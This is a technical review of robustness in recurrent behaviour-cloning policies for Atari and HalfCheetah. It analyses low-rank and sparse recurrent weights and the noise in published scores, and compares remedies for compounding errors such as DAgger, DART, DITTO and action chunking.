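In a plain recurrent network, each hidden state affects the next only through the recurrent weight matrix, so restricting that matrix should limit how far a disturbance can spread. Tumma and colleagues limited the rank of each recurrent matrix and fixed a random share of its entries at zero, testing these restrictions separately and together.

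### Low-rank and sparse recurrent weights

A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each part of the singular value decomposition takes the hidden state's component along a direction v_i, multiplies it by the singular value σ_i, and outputs the result along another direction, u_i. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Keeping only the r parts with the largest singular values gives the best rank-r approximation.

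Tumma and colleagues start from a random orthogonal matrix, keep r parts, and store them as the product of two thin matrices. For 64 hidden units, W_1 is 64 × r and W_2 is r × 64. The recurrent weights are then

W_rec = (W_1 W_2) ⊙ M

where M is a random mask of zeros and ones. Each entry of M is zero with probability s, the sparsity. Training changes W_1 and W_2 but never M. The full-rank networks have one ordinary matrix in place of the product, and the gated networks use the same construction for every recurrent matrix they contain.

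At rank r, the two thin matrices hold 128r weights in total. Rank 16 gives 2,048 weights, the average number left in a full matrix at a sparsity of 0.5. Rank 27 roughly matches a sparsity of 0.2, and rank 5 roughly matches 0.8. Rank 1 would match a sparsity of about 0.95, but Tumma and colleagues left out that sparsity because such networks were hard to train.

A plain recurrent network of rank 1 carries a single number from one step to the next, the hidden state's component along v_1. In unperturbed Seaquest, this network reached 94% of the expert's return, compared with 92% at full rank, so the clone seems to need very little memory there.

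The sparsity setting also affects rank. Herbert and Ostojic (2022), in *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied the rank-one networks that this design generalises and pointed out that a random mask makes a low-rank matrix formally full-rank. The recurrent matrices in a network labelled "rank 5, sparsity 0.2" therefore no longer have rank 5, although each still has only 640 trainable weights.

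The sparsity mask mostly preserves the low-rank structure. In Herbert and Ostojic's rank-one case, it multiplies the original eigenvalue by 1 − s, where s is the sparsity, and adds a cloud of small eigenvalues around zero. A similar calculation for rank 5 and sparsity 0.2 gives five singular values near 0.8 and 59 others below about 0.2.

### The matrix before training

Tumma and colleagues prove how sparsity and rank affect W_rec at the start of training. Its spectral radius, their proxy for the memory horizon, falls with sparsity and rises with rank. Its spectral norm also falls with sparsity but does not depend on rank.

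The rank results hold for the orthogonal matrices used in the experiments. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so removing singular components leaves the spectral norm at 1 as long as one component remains. The truncated matrix has the same eigenvalues as a matrix with r columns of an orthogonal matrix and zeros elsewhere. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the r × r corner block. When the number of units, n, is large, these lie within √(r/n) of zero, which bounds the spectral radius.

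The sparsity results assume that the matrix entries are independent. A mask then lowers the variance of each entry from 1/n to (1 − s)/n. By the circular law, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius √(1 − s), and the spectral norm is 2√(1 − s).

The entries of an orthogonal matrix depend on each other because every singular value must be 1. Masking some entries breaks this constraint. Tumma and colleagues found that their formulas become accurate at high sparsity, but that the spectral norm rises before it falls as sparsity increases. For a large matrix, theory gives a norm of about 1.4 at a sparsity of 0.2, so the mildly sparse networks started with a larger norm than the full ones.

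| Recurrent matrix, 64 units | Weights | Spectral radius | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 16 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sparsity 0.5 | about 2,048 | 0.71 | about 1.3 |
| Rank 5 | 640 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Sparsity 0.8 | about 819 | 0.45 | about 0.9 |

These values are for large matrices, so individual matrices with 64 units will differ a little. For the same number of weights, reducing the rank lowers the spectral radius more than increasing sparsity does.

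### Why singular values might affect robustness

Suppose a perturbed frame changes the hidden state by a vector e of length 1. If we ignore the tanh and any gates, the next hidden state changes by W_rec e. The spectral norm of W_rec is the greatest length this change can have over all directions of e.

A random disturbance rarely does. Its typical length after one step is

√((σ_1² + σ_2² + … + σ_n²)/n)

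which is 0.5 for the rank-16 matrix and 0.71 for the half-sparse one. The rank-16 matrix passes on 16 directions unchanged in length and blocks the other 48 completely. The sparse matrix lets some of nearly every direction through.

Tumma and colleagues measure this difference by sorting the singular values, dividing them by the largest, and looking at how quickly they fall. Fast decay means that the matrix transmits few directions, which they take as a sign of robustness. At one point in the main text they write that decay gets faster as rank increases, but the plots in their appendix show faster decay at lower rank, both before and after training. Before training this must be true, since a rank-5 matrix has no nonzero singular values after the fifth.

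They also report that sparsity slows the decay of the singular values. This is true for low-rank matrices, where the mask turns zeros into small positive values. It can't be true for the full-rank matrices before training, because their singular values are all equal and any change to them introduces decay.

After training, the spectral norm was lower in networks with lower rank or higher sparsity, and it stayed closer to 1 in CfCs than in plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. The norms of the input weights differed much less between architectures. Tumma and colleagues conclude that CfCs are more robust because they amplify disturbances less, and that low rank works better than sparsity because it blocks more directions.

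There are some gaps in this argument. The matrix blocks useful information in the discarded directions along with the noise. A perturbation also reaches the hidden state through the convolutional layers and the input weights, which the design leaves at full size. (Tumma and colleagues tried making the input weights low-rank and sparse as well, and performance got much worse.)

An LSTM's gated cell bypasses the recurrent matrix, so it can hold 64 separate numbers even at rank 5, which a CfC cannot do. Low rank might therefore suit a CfC better than an LSTM, although nobody seems to have tested this.

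Tumma and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the hidden state's movements occupy during play, using the share of variance explained by the first five principal components. The part of the movement driven by recurrent weights had fewer dimensions at low rank. This is guaranteed for ranks 1 and 5, because a matrix's output can't vary in more directions than its rank. With noisy observations, the part driven by the inputs also had fewer dimensions at low rank, which is more informative because the input weights were unrestricted. They suggest that a steadier hidden state leads to steadier actions and therefore less varied observations. But a clone that gets stuck or dies early would produce the same pattern.

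### Scores with perturbed observations

Tumma and colleagues' main result is that low-rank CfCs with little sparsity are the most robust. The next table gives expert-normalised returns with perturbed observations for each ordinary network, and the average over all 20 combinations of rank and sparsity, calculated from the paper's printed scores.

| Network | Seaquest, full | Seaquest, average | Alien, full | Alien, average | HalfCheetah, full | HalfCheetah, average |
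|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| RNN | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| LSTM | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GRU | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| CNN (no memory) | 0.58 | – | 0.67 | – | 0.84 | – |

(The original HalfCheetah table labels two blocks of rows as LSTM. The order of the other tables implies that the second is the GRU.)

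CfCs had a clear lead in Seaquest. They had the highest score outright in 15 of the 20 combinations of rank and sparsity, so the lead does not depend on one network that happened to score well. But it does not carry over to the other environments. In Alien, the ordinary CfC was the worst of the five networks, and GRUs had the best average. In HalfCheetah, the averages were almost the same.

All the published measurements of singular values, memory and dimensionality come from the Seaquest networks. They may explain why CfCs did well in that game, but if the reason were a general property of the architecture, CfCs should also have had an advantage in Alien.

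The effect of rank on the CfC is less regular. These are its scores with no sparsity:

| Rank | 1 | 5 | 16 | 27 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, perturbed | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| Alien, perturbed | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Alien, unperturbed | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| HalfCheetah, perturbed | 0.842 | 0.915 | 0.860 | 0.822 | 0.900 |

In Seaquest, the full-rank CfC without sparsity has the highest score in the table, 1.28, followed by the entry with rank 5 and a sparsity of 0.2, at 1.26. If "most robust" means the highest score, the headline claim is therefore wrong for the game that Tumma and colleagues use to present it. In HalfCheetah, the difference between 0.915 and 0.900 is too small to matter.

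The effect is largest in Alien, where the rank-5 CfC scored 1.10 with perturbation but only 0.52 without it, while the full-rank CfC scored higher without perturbation. Perturbation is unlikely to have improved the rank-5 clone's play. If it didn't, the expert must have lost at least half of its own score for the ratio of the clone's score to the expert's to rise from 0.52 to 1.10. The rank-5 clone would then be a mediocre player that perturbation hardly affects, and someone choosing between the two networks would need to know how often frames will be perturbed.

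The evidence for low rank is stronger when all the architectures are included. Averaged over the four sparsity levels, rank 5 beat full rank in 11 of the 12 pairings of architecture and environment, all except the GRU in HalfCheetah. If rank made no difference and the pairings were independent, a result at least this good would have a probability of 0.3%. But the pairings share experts and perturbations, and rank 5 is the best of four low ranks. The other three beat full rank in only 6 to 8 pairings. There is therefore moderate evidence that a rank of about 5 helps both CfCs and other recurrent networks under perturbation. The gain ranged from almost nothing in HalfCheetah to 0.25 for the CfC in Alien.

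The claim that sparsity does not help holds mainly for CfCs. Averaged over ranks, their Seaquest score fell from 1.05 with no sparsity to 0.85 at a sparsity of 0.8, while the LSTM's rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

### How noisy the tables are

In Seaquest, the full-rank CfC scored 1.28, 0.95, 0.59 and 0.98 under perturbation as sparsity rose from 0 to 0.8. These changes are far larger than the reported standard errors of 0.03 or 0.04, and probably come from differences between training runs, as with the unperturbed HalfCheetah scores.

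One way to estimate this noise is to fit separate effects of rank and sparsity on the score and measure the remaining variation. For the CfCs, the remaining standard deviation is 0.13 in Seaquest and 0.21 in Alien. This is several times the typical reported standard error, though some of it could be a real interaction between rank and sparsity.

With noise of this size, the standard error of a difference between two entries is about 0.19 in Seaquest and 0.30 in Alien. In Seaquest, the full-rank CfC leads the rank-5 CfC (1.28 against 1.12) by less than one standard error. It leads the ordinary LSTM by 3.7 standard errors, if the LSTM's scores are equally noisy. In Alien, the difference between 1.10 and 0.44 is 2.2 standard errors, and it stands out partly because it is among the largest of many possible differences.

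Five of the Alien scores look like faults. Two LSTMs and two GRUs scored exactly 0.08 with a standard error of 0.0, and a third GRU scored 0.10, although the same networks scored between 0.54 and 0.93 without perturbation. Policies that respond to the screen would not all get the same tiny score in every episode, so either these got stuck in the same way or something went wrong in the test. Leaving out these scores raises the GRU's average in Alien from 0.71 to 0.82, well above the CfC's 0.65.

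A direct test of rank would need far fewer configurations and far more seeds per configuration. Reducing the standard error of the difference between the rank-5 and full-rank CfCs in Seaquest to 0.05 would take about 44 seeds of each. That is 88 networks, fewer than the 243 that Tumma and colleagues trained per environment.

### The task dimension gap

Tumma and colleagues offer a further explanation for why low rank should help. They propose that offline training on the recordings, which include no perturbed frames, tends to produce high-rank changes in the recurrent weights, while robust play under perturbation needs low-rank dynamics. They call this mismatch the "task dimension gap" and argue that CfCs do well because they stay closer to the low-rank structure they start with.

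The idea builds on Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, who split the trained recurrent matrix into its starting value and the change that training made:

W = W_0 + ΔW

They trained networks of 256 units on three simple tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the sign of the latest pulse. To find out how many dimensions of ΔW mattered, they replaced it with its best rank-R approximation, kept W_0 as it was, and measured the loss. They define the functional rank as the lowest R that brings the loss below 5% of its initial value. It was between 2 and 10 in all three tasks, although training did not limit the rank.

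Tumma and colleagues did not repeat this measurement. They compared the Frobenius norms of W_0 and ΔW, found that ΔW had the larger norm, and concluded that their harder tasks had led to higher-rank changes. But the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it measures a matrix's size, not its rank. A rank-1 matrix whose nonzero singular value is 8 and a rank-64 matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1 both have a Frobenius norm of 8.

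Network width also affects the comparison. The norm of W_0 grows with the square root of the number of units, while Schuessler and colleagues found that the norm of ΔW does not grow with width. W_0 in a 64-unit network therefore has half the norm it has in a comparable 256-unit network, so the norm of ΔW can exceed it more easily, whatever the task. The smaller ΔW in CfCs shows that training changed each of their matrices less, which may be relevant to robustness but isn't evidence about rank.

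The saved networks would be enough for a proper test:

1. Compute ΔW for each full-rank network and replace it with approximations of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, leaving W_0 alone.
2. At each rank, measure the offline loss, the unperturbed return and the perturbed return.
3. Compare the ranks at which the three measures are best.

If the gap exists, some truncated networks should have a higher loss on the recordings than the original but a better return under perturbation. If all three measures improve together up to full rank, there is no gap. W_0 has to stay in place because the two parts work together. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled its entries, performance usually collapsed.

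A second test would compare the same network after offline and closed-loop training. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, did this for a much simpler task, with a network of 100 units pushing a mass towards a target. The network observes the mass's position but has to infer its velocity from memory. They trained one copy by having it control the mass, and an identical copy to imitate a trained network's responses to random inputs. The two copies reached similar solutions but changed in different ways during training. Partway through, the imitating copy got much worse at controlling the mass, although its imitation loss was still falling.

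Training produced low-rank changes, often close to rank 1. This is relevant to the task dimension gap because it shows that closed-loop control can lead to low rank without any restriction on the weights. But Ger and Barak compared the two networks' learning paths, not their final ranks, so their result doesn't show that offline training leads to higher ranks. The same comparison in Seaquest, with a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, would be closer to what Tumma and colleagues have in mind.

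### A task that needs high rank

Low rank can also make a policy less robust. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained recurrent agents with PPO to move along a track and stop in an unmarked reward zone, though a signal marked the zone in half of the training trials. The agents observed their speed, which varied randomly from step to step, but not their position, so they had to estimate it by adding up their movements.

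After training, the researchers reduced the recurrent matrix to its k largest components. At the usual speeds, five components were enough to get more than 75% of the rewards, but getting over 99% took at least 224. When the agent moved at half the usual speed, which it had never done in training, a version with 128 components got no rewards on trials without the signal, while the untruncated network still found the zone.

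They traced the failure by changing the speed for a single step. In the full network, the two largest components hold an estimate of position. The sudden change made this estimate wrong, and the network corrected it on the next step. With only two components, the error remained, because the correction came from many weak components that a low-rank matrix lacks.

This experiment differs from Tumma and colleagues' in three ways that could explain the opposite result. The agent's memory has to be exact, whereas a Seaquest player can see the submarine on the screen. The network must take a change in speed into account, while a blurred frame is best ignored. Hawes and Nolan also removed the weak parts after training. A network that has low rank from the start might learn to make its corrections in another way, so training one on the track task would be a useful check. For now, their result is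 a reason not to expect low rank to help when the clone has to keep count of something it can't see.

### Vision networks, training and scale

The recurrent module is a small part of an Atari clone's network, and the rest may matter more when images are perturbed. Lechner and colleagues (2022) compared 21 vision networks without recurrent memory, including convolutional networks, Transformers and other designs that divide the image into patches. They tuned and trained every network the same way: a long run without early stopping, a learning rate that fell in steps, and random changes to the brightness and contrast of the training images.

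The first test used about five hours of real driving, recorded in different seasons and at different times of day. Each network learned to steer from the summer and winter recordings only, then drove in a simulator built from the whole set. None of the 21 networks crashed in 200 runs in each of these two seasons. Each network also drove 600 times in autumn, in spring and at night, conditions that were not in the training data. Every network crashed in some of these runs, although one had no crashes in autumn. The best left the road in 15% of these runs and the worst in 40%.

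The second test used clones of DQN experts in 13 Atari games. With normal observations, the networks did about equally well. The main exceptions were two versions of the gMLP design that lost every point in Pong. In Seaquest, the networks averaged between 3,873 and 4,574 points, compared with the expert's 3,177.

They then perturbed the images in four of the games with the same five kinds of change that Tumma and colleagues later used. The sizes of the changes are known here. For example, cutouts were 6 × 6 or 12 × 12 pixels, and brightness shifted by 16 or 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The average score fell by about 30% in both Alien and Seaquest. Differences between networks grew, with Seaquest scores ranging from 1,938 to 3,586. No design was best in every game, and the best one in Seaquest was only average in Beam Rider.

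These results weaken a comparison by Tumma and colleagues that seems to favor recurrence. Their memoryless network fell well short of the expert in unperturbed Seaquest and Alien, but Lechner and colleagues' simplest convolutional network beat its expert in both games. Lechner and colleagues used a different expert, four stacked frames and more varied recordings, so the memoryless network's weak result may have more to do with data and training than with its lack of memory.

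The two papers share three authors but reach different conclusions. Tumma and colleagues treat poor performance under changed conditions as an architectural problem. The 2022 study recommends looking at other factors, such as the diversity of the data. A later version of that study, *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2024), reports that scale is the strongest factor under changed conditions, whatever the architecture.

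In the 2022 driving results, the larger version crashed less often in six of the eight designs tested in two sizes. The larger gMLP had half as many crashes as the smaller one. The pattern is much weaker in the perturbed Atari games, where the larger version scored higher in 19 of 32 comparisons, hardly more than chance would produce.

Scale and low rank are compatible because they apply to different parts of the network. Cutting the CfC's recurrent matrices from full rank to rank 5 removes about 10,000 weights, while the three convolutional layers in front of it have about 620,000. An experiment could vary both by pairing each of two vision networks, one small and one large, with rank-5 and full-rank recurrent modules, all trained on the same recordings. If the benefit of low rank disappeared with the larger vision network, low rank would mainly be compensating for noise that a better vision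 network could remove before it reached the hidden state.

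## Training on states the imitator reaches

Recording more expert episodes may not add examples of recovering from mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human player. Adding more of the player's laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were all very similar. The falls stopped when the controller drove and the human supplied the correct steering for the positions it reached.

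### DAgger

Ross and colleagues call this method dataset aggregation, or DAgger:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the imitator play, and record what it observes.
3. Label each of these observations with the action the expert would take.
4. Add the labelled observations to all the earlier data, and retrain the imitator on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the version that performs best in validation.

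In the kart game, each round added one lap of training data, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Plain clones often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger clones also got stuck, but the expert then labeled those positions, and the clones learned to escape.

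The expert can also take over on some steps during data collection. In Mario, halving the expert's share of the steps each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the imitator played alone after the first round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the expert's help kept the early rounds from filling with frames of Mario stuck in one place.

DAgger adds labels as well as new states, so its gains could come from the larger dataset. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the two effects in a robot task:

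| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's states | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Imitator's states | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Expert's states | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Training on the imitator's states raised success by 21 percentage points with the same number of labels, while using four times as many labels on the expert's states raised it by 12. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round, which brought success to 87.1%.

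### The guarantee and the cost of labels

The theory treats each round as a prediction game. The current imitator chooses actions, and its score is its error on the states it reaches. Retraining on all the data so far keeps its average error over the rounds close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one imitator in the series must do as well as the average, which gives

J(imitator) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

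This bound has the same form as the earlier one for tasks that allow recovery, and u is again the cost of the worst single mistake. It replaces ε′ with ε_N, the lowest average error that any one policy available to the learner could achieve on the states from all N rounds.

Like the earlier bound, the guarantee is weak if one mistake can ruin the episode. It is also weak if the network is too small to copy the expert on all the states, because ε_N then stays high. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also requires roughly uT rounds, up to a constant factor. For 1,000 steps and u = 10, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds, far more than the kart experiment needed.

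DAgger is laborious if a person has to supply the labels, but a DQN can label each frame with one pass through its network. Labelling 100 HalfCheetah episodes with the PPO expert would take 100,000 passes, which is little computation compared with training the expert. The labels, like the Q-values, may be less reliable in states that the expert rarely reached in training.

Ordinary DAgger rollouts contain clean frames, so they would not prepare a clone for Tumma and colleagues' perturbation tests. The experimenter could blur some of the clone's frames and have the DQN label the clean originals. The clone would then learn the right action for a blurred frame, but the test would no longer measure robustness to changes the clone had never seen.

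### Labels for whole sequences

A recurrent imitator's action depends on its hidden state as well as the current frame, so a labelled frame alone is an incomplete training example. Suppose a clone misses a shark at step 400 of a Seaquest episode. If the experimenter adds only the next 50 frames to the data and starts them from a hidden state of zeros, the clone learns to recover with an empty memory, whereas in the game its hidden state will reflect the previous 400 steps.

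The experimenter has to save the imitator's whole episode and label every step. In training, the network runs through the episode from the start, so each label is paired with a hidden state built from the imitator's own history. Recomputing the hidden states also avoids using saved ones that are out of date because the network's weights have since changed.

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) used this procedure for a simulated robot arm defending a goal in air hockey. The arm took 50 actions per second, and the puck's position was hidden for up to 400 milliseconds in most tests. The expert was DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent with a recurrent memory. To label an imitator's episode, the expert processed the same observations and the imitator's previous commands in order, updating its own memory. Labelling with a DQN, which has no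 memory, would not require this step.

The imitators had hidden states of 64 numbers, like those of Tumma and colleagues. Fan and Obst trained them on 64-step segments and carried the hidden state from one segment to the next. In a pilot, an imitator trained only on the expert's episodes saved 67.1% of shots when the puck stayed visible. After one round of DAgger, the same architecture saved 98.7%. The pilot used one training seed and did not control for the amount of data, but a 32-point rise is too large to be explained by a few lucky shots.

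In the main study, every type of imitator received one round of DAgger. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, all five recurrent types saved between 97.8% and 98.8% of shots, and the expert saved 98.2%. Training on the imitator's states did not make the recurrent types equally robust to noise. When Fan and Obst added 5 mm of noise to the visible puck positions without retraining, a network with a purely linear memory saved 98.5% of shots, and a GRU saved 92.9%.

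DAgger also discourages copying the previous action, because in the imitator's own episodes that action may have been a mistake, and the label gives the action the expert would take instead. Swamy and colleagues prove that training on histories from the imitator's own episodes can bring its average reward close to the expert's over long episodes, even if the expert has hidden information. The result requires that the history eventually reveal that information and that early mistakes be recoverable.

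*Imitation Learning with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that needs less computation, for tasks like image captioning where the network's previous output is its next input. During training, the network sometimes receives its own prediction instead of the correct one, while the loss still uses the correct label. This would not help a clone whose only inputs are recorded frames, because its predictions don't affect its hidden state. Its mistakes can change its later inputs only if its actions are run in the emulator.

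### Adding noise while the expert plays

Laskey and colleagues developed DART to record how an expert recovers from errors without putting a poor imitator in control. The expert controls the robot while the program adds random noise to the expert's actions. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the expert corrects for this. The training label is the action the expert intended, without the noise.

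DART sets the noise to resemble the imitator's mistakes. It trains an imitator on the first demonstrations and compares its actions with the expert's. For continuous actions, the noise has the covariance

Σ = average of (a − a*)(a − a*)ᵀ

where a is the imitator's action and a* the expert's. If the imitator tends to make errors in two joints at once, the noise disturbs those joints together. DART can also scale the noise up or down to match a guess at the final imitator's error.

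For discrete actions, the program replaces the expert's action with a different, random one as often as the clone disagrees with the expert. If the clone disagrees with a DQN expert on 5% of frames, about 50 actions in a 1,000-step episode would be random.

In HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, DART did about as well as DAgger, while plain cloning fell behind in Walker and Humanoid. Adding noise of a fixed size, equal in all directions, worked badly. In Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained the policy after every demonstration. The noise DART adds to the expert's actions lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas DAgger's imitators earned over 80% less than the expert while collecting data. Performing that poorly is harmless in a simulator but can damage a real robot.

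DART also helped when four people controlled a real robot that had to reach a bottle behind other objects. Success rose from 49% with plain cloning to 79%, though doubling the noise setting reduced it to 72%.

The simulated imitators were memoryless and trained on separate steps, whereas a recurrent imitator would need to train on complete noisy episodes. Its hidden state would reflect the effects of small disturbances, but seldom those of a long series of mistakes. At a noise rate of 5%, the chance that any given five steps in a row are all random is about one in three million. DAgger has an advantage when a clone keeps making the same mistake, which can take it much further from the expert's path.

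The random actions in Lechner and colleagues' 2022 Atari recordings served a similar purpose, but the study did not include clones trained without them, so their effect is unknown.

### Practising in a learned world model

DAgger and DART need the environment during data collection. *DITTO* (DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy to recover from its own mistakes using only recorded data. It first trained a world model, a recurrent network that predicts how the game will respond to each action. The policy then practised inside this model instead of in the game.

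The world model compresses the game's recent history into a vector, the latent state. Each practice run begins at a latent state from an expert recording and lasts 15 steps. The policy chooses the actions, the model predicts the next latent states, and the reward at each step depends on how close they are to the expert's:

r = (z_E · z) / max(‖z_E‖, ‖z‖)²

where z_E is the expert's latent state at that step and z is the policy's. The reward is 1 if the two match, and 0.5 if z points in the same direction but is half as long. A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total, so the policy learns to return to the expert's path after a mistake. When it plays the real game, it chooses each action from the world model's latent state, which also serves as its memory.

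DITTO matched or exceeded the expert's average score in all five Atari games it was tested on. It also did at least as well as behaviour cloning with the same number of expert episodes, which ranged from 4 to 1,000. In Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert, most methods reached the expert's level with only four episodes, so those two games were of little use for comparing methods.

Training the whole system took more than four episodes, however, because the world model needed 1,000 recorded episodes, ten times as many as Tumma and colleagues collected per environment. World models trained on episodes from a much weaker agent instead of the expert worked about as well. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that this was because both sets of episodes covered similar situations.

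The ordinary clone did not have access to the 1,000 extra episodes. DITTO also matched or beat a fairer baseline, a clone that received the world model's latent states as input. The experts were PPO agents rather than DQNs.

Errors in the world model are the main risk. If its predicted probabilities for the next state can be wrong by up to α, the theoretical limit on the loss in return includes the term

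α R_max / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the highest reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, an α of 1% is enough to make this term as large as the highest possible return. A world model trained only on a strong DQN's games would probably be least accurate just after mistakes the DQN never made. The steps that an Ape-X DQN stores during training would be a better source, since they include a lot of poor play.

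### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking changes how often the policy chooses actions, and it needs only the original recordings for training. The policy predicts the next k actions from one observation, carries out some or all of them, and then takes a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues' theory gives one reason to expect this to help with continuous actions.

In Park and Levine's tests, single-action policies failed almost completely, while policies using 25-action chunks worked much better. The simulated robot arms took 50 actions per second, so each chunk lasted half a second. The demonstrator was a program designed to move like a person. It could supply effectively unlimited demonstrations, so lack of data and overfitting can't explain why the single-action policies failed.

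Delayed policies choose a new action at every step, but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking helps only because the policy chooses less often and so has fewer chances to err, delayed policies should not do as well. In Park and Levine's test, a policy with a random delay of 0 to 9 steps did well, though not as well as chunking.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared such policies on many more tasks, using recordings of people. These are success rates for the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90 and for Tool Hang, a difficult assembly task:

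| Policy | LIBERO-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunk of actions | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action, fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

Choosing actions less often was therefore unnecessary in LIBERO-90. Compounding errors may still matter, because an older observation contains less of the policy's accumulated error. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper limit on error growth for delayed and chunked policies. For Tool Hang, they suggest that a chunking policy behaves like a group of policies with different delays, whose errors partly cancel out. The random delay uses the same group, which would explain why it recovered most of the gap.

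Another explanation is that the demonstrator's actions depend on more than the current observation. People opening a drawer, for example, often pause at the handle. The current frame doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only that frame can't reliably choose when to move. A chunk can include the whole pause. When Park and Levine made their demonstrator generate a new plan at every step, the gap between single actions and chunks shrank but did not disappear.

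### Longer context

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, found stronger support for the demonstrator's memory as the cause. Their policies observed the last two frames and predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many of these the robot executed before observing again. An intermediate number worked best in all four simulated tasks when the demonstrations came from humans, while observing after every action worked best when they came from experts that used only recent frames. Adding pauses and hidden plans to one of these experts made it better again to execute more actions between observations.

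With only 100 demonstrations from an expert without hidden memory, carrying out actions in chunks of four worked best, which suggests that compounding errors were important there. With 200 or more demonstrations, chunks no longer had an advantage.

Zeng and colleagues then gave the policies more past frames to help them infer what the demonstrator was doing. With 1,000 demonstrations of a furniture assembly task, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. In a real task, where a robot had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, a policy with eight frames and two actions at a time succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 75% for one with two frames and eight actions. Each of the pill-task figures comes from only 20 trials, so the difference could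 be due to chance, but the pattern was similar in the other tasks.

Longer context was not always better. With 200 scripted demonstrations, long-context policies still did poorly when they carried out fewer than four actions at a time. In both real tasks, success fell when the context grew from 8 to 12 frames. Park and Levine's policies also got worse with 24 past states, even with unlimited data. Zeng and colleagues' furniture policies had a separate image encoder for older frames, and training sometimes hid the features of the latest frames to force the policy to use the older ones. These design differences may explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has tested the two designs on the same tasks.

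### Chunks and context in Atari

There is less reason to use chunking for Tumma and colleagues' clones, because a standard DQN chooses each action from a few recent frames and has no hidden plan or pause to reproduce. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, policies that used a new observation after every action copied experts of this kind best, given enough data.

Slow reactions also hurt performance in Atari games. At 15 actions per second, a 25-action chunk would take 1.7 seconds, and a shark can ram the submarine in less time than that. Even a four-action chunk would leave the clone unable to respond for about a quarter of a second. Sticky actions would make this worse, because the clone could not correct for a repeated action until the chunk ended.

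Chunking would not reduce the share of actions affected by perturbed frames. If 10% of frames are blurred and a memoryless clone chooses four actions from each frame it uses, 10% of its actions still depend on a blurred frame, but they come in groups of four. Averaging the predictions of several overlapping chunks could soften the effect of one bad frame, but it would slow the clone's reactions.

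HalfCheetah is a better candidate because its gait is regular and its actions are continuous. A chunk of two to four actions would last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But the PPO expert also acts on the current observation, and the recurrent clones were already within 7% of its return, so there is little left to gain without perturbations.

A recurrent clone already has a longer context in its hidden state. Since the DQN's choice depends only on recent frames, older frames add no information about that choice when the observations are clean. They could help when a frame is blurred or partly covered, because the clone can use them to estimate the missing part. This benefit differs from the one Zeng and colleagues measured, and it requires a memory of only a few frames.

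### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Work for the expert | Access to the environment | Data beyond ordinary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Labels every state the imitator visits | Imitator plays between training rounds | Imitator's labelled episodes |
| DART | Plays with noise added to its actions | Expert plays | Noisy demonstrations, which can replace ordinary ones |
| DITTO | None after recording | None after recording | 1,000 episodes for the world model, from any policy with good coverage |
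| Action chunking | None | None | None |
| Longer context | None | None | None, but may need more demonstrations |

Averaging the weights also needs only the original recordings, and researchers can combine it with any of these methods.

Tumma and colleagues had both the experts and the simulators, so DAgger would have been practical. DITTO makes more sense when only recordings are available. DART makes more sense when an imitator's mistakes would be dangerous or the expert can't label the imitator's play.

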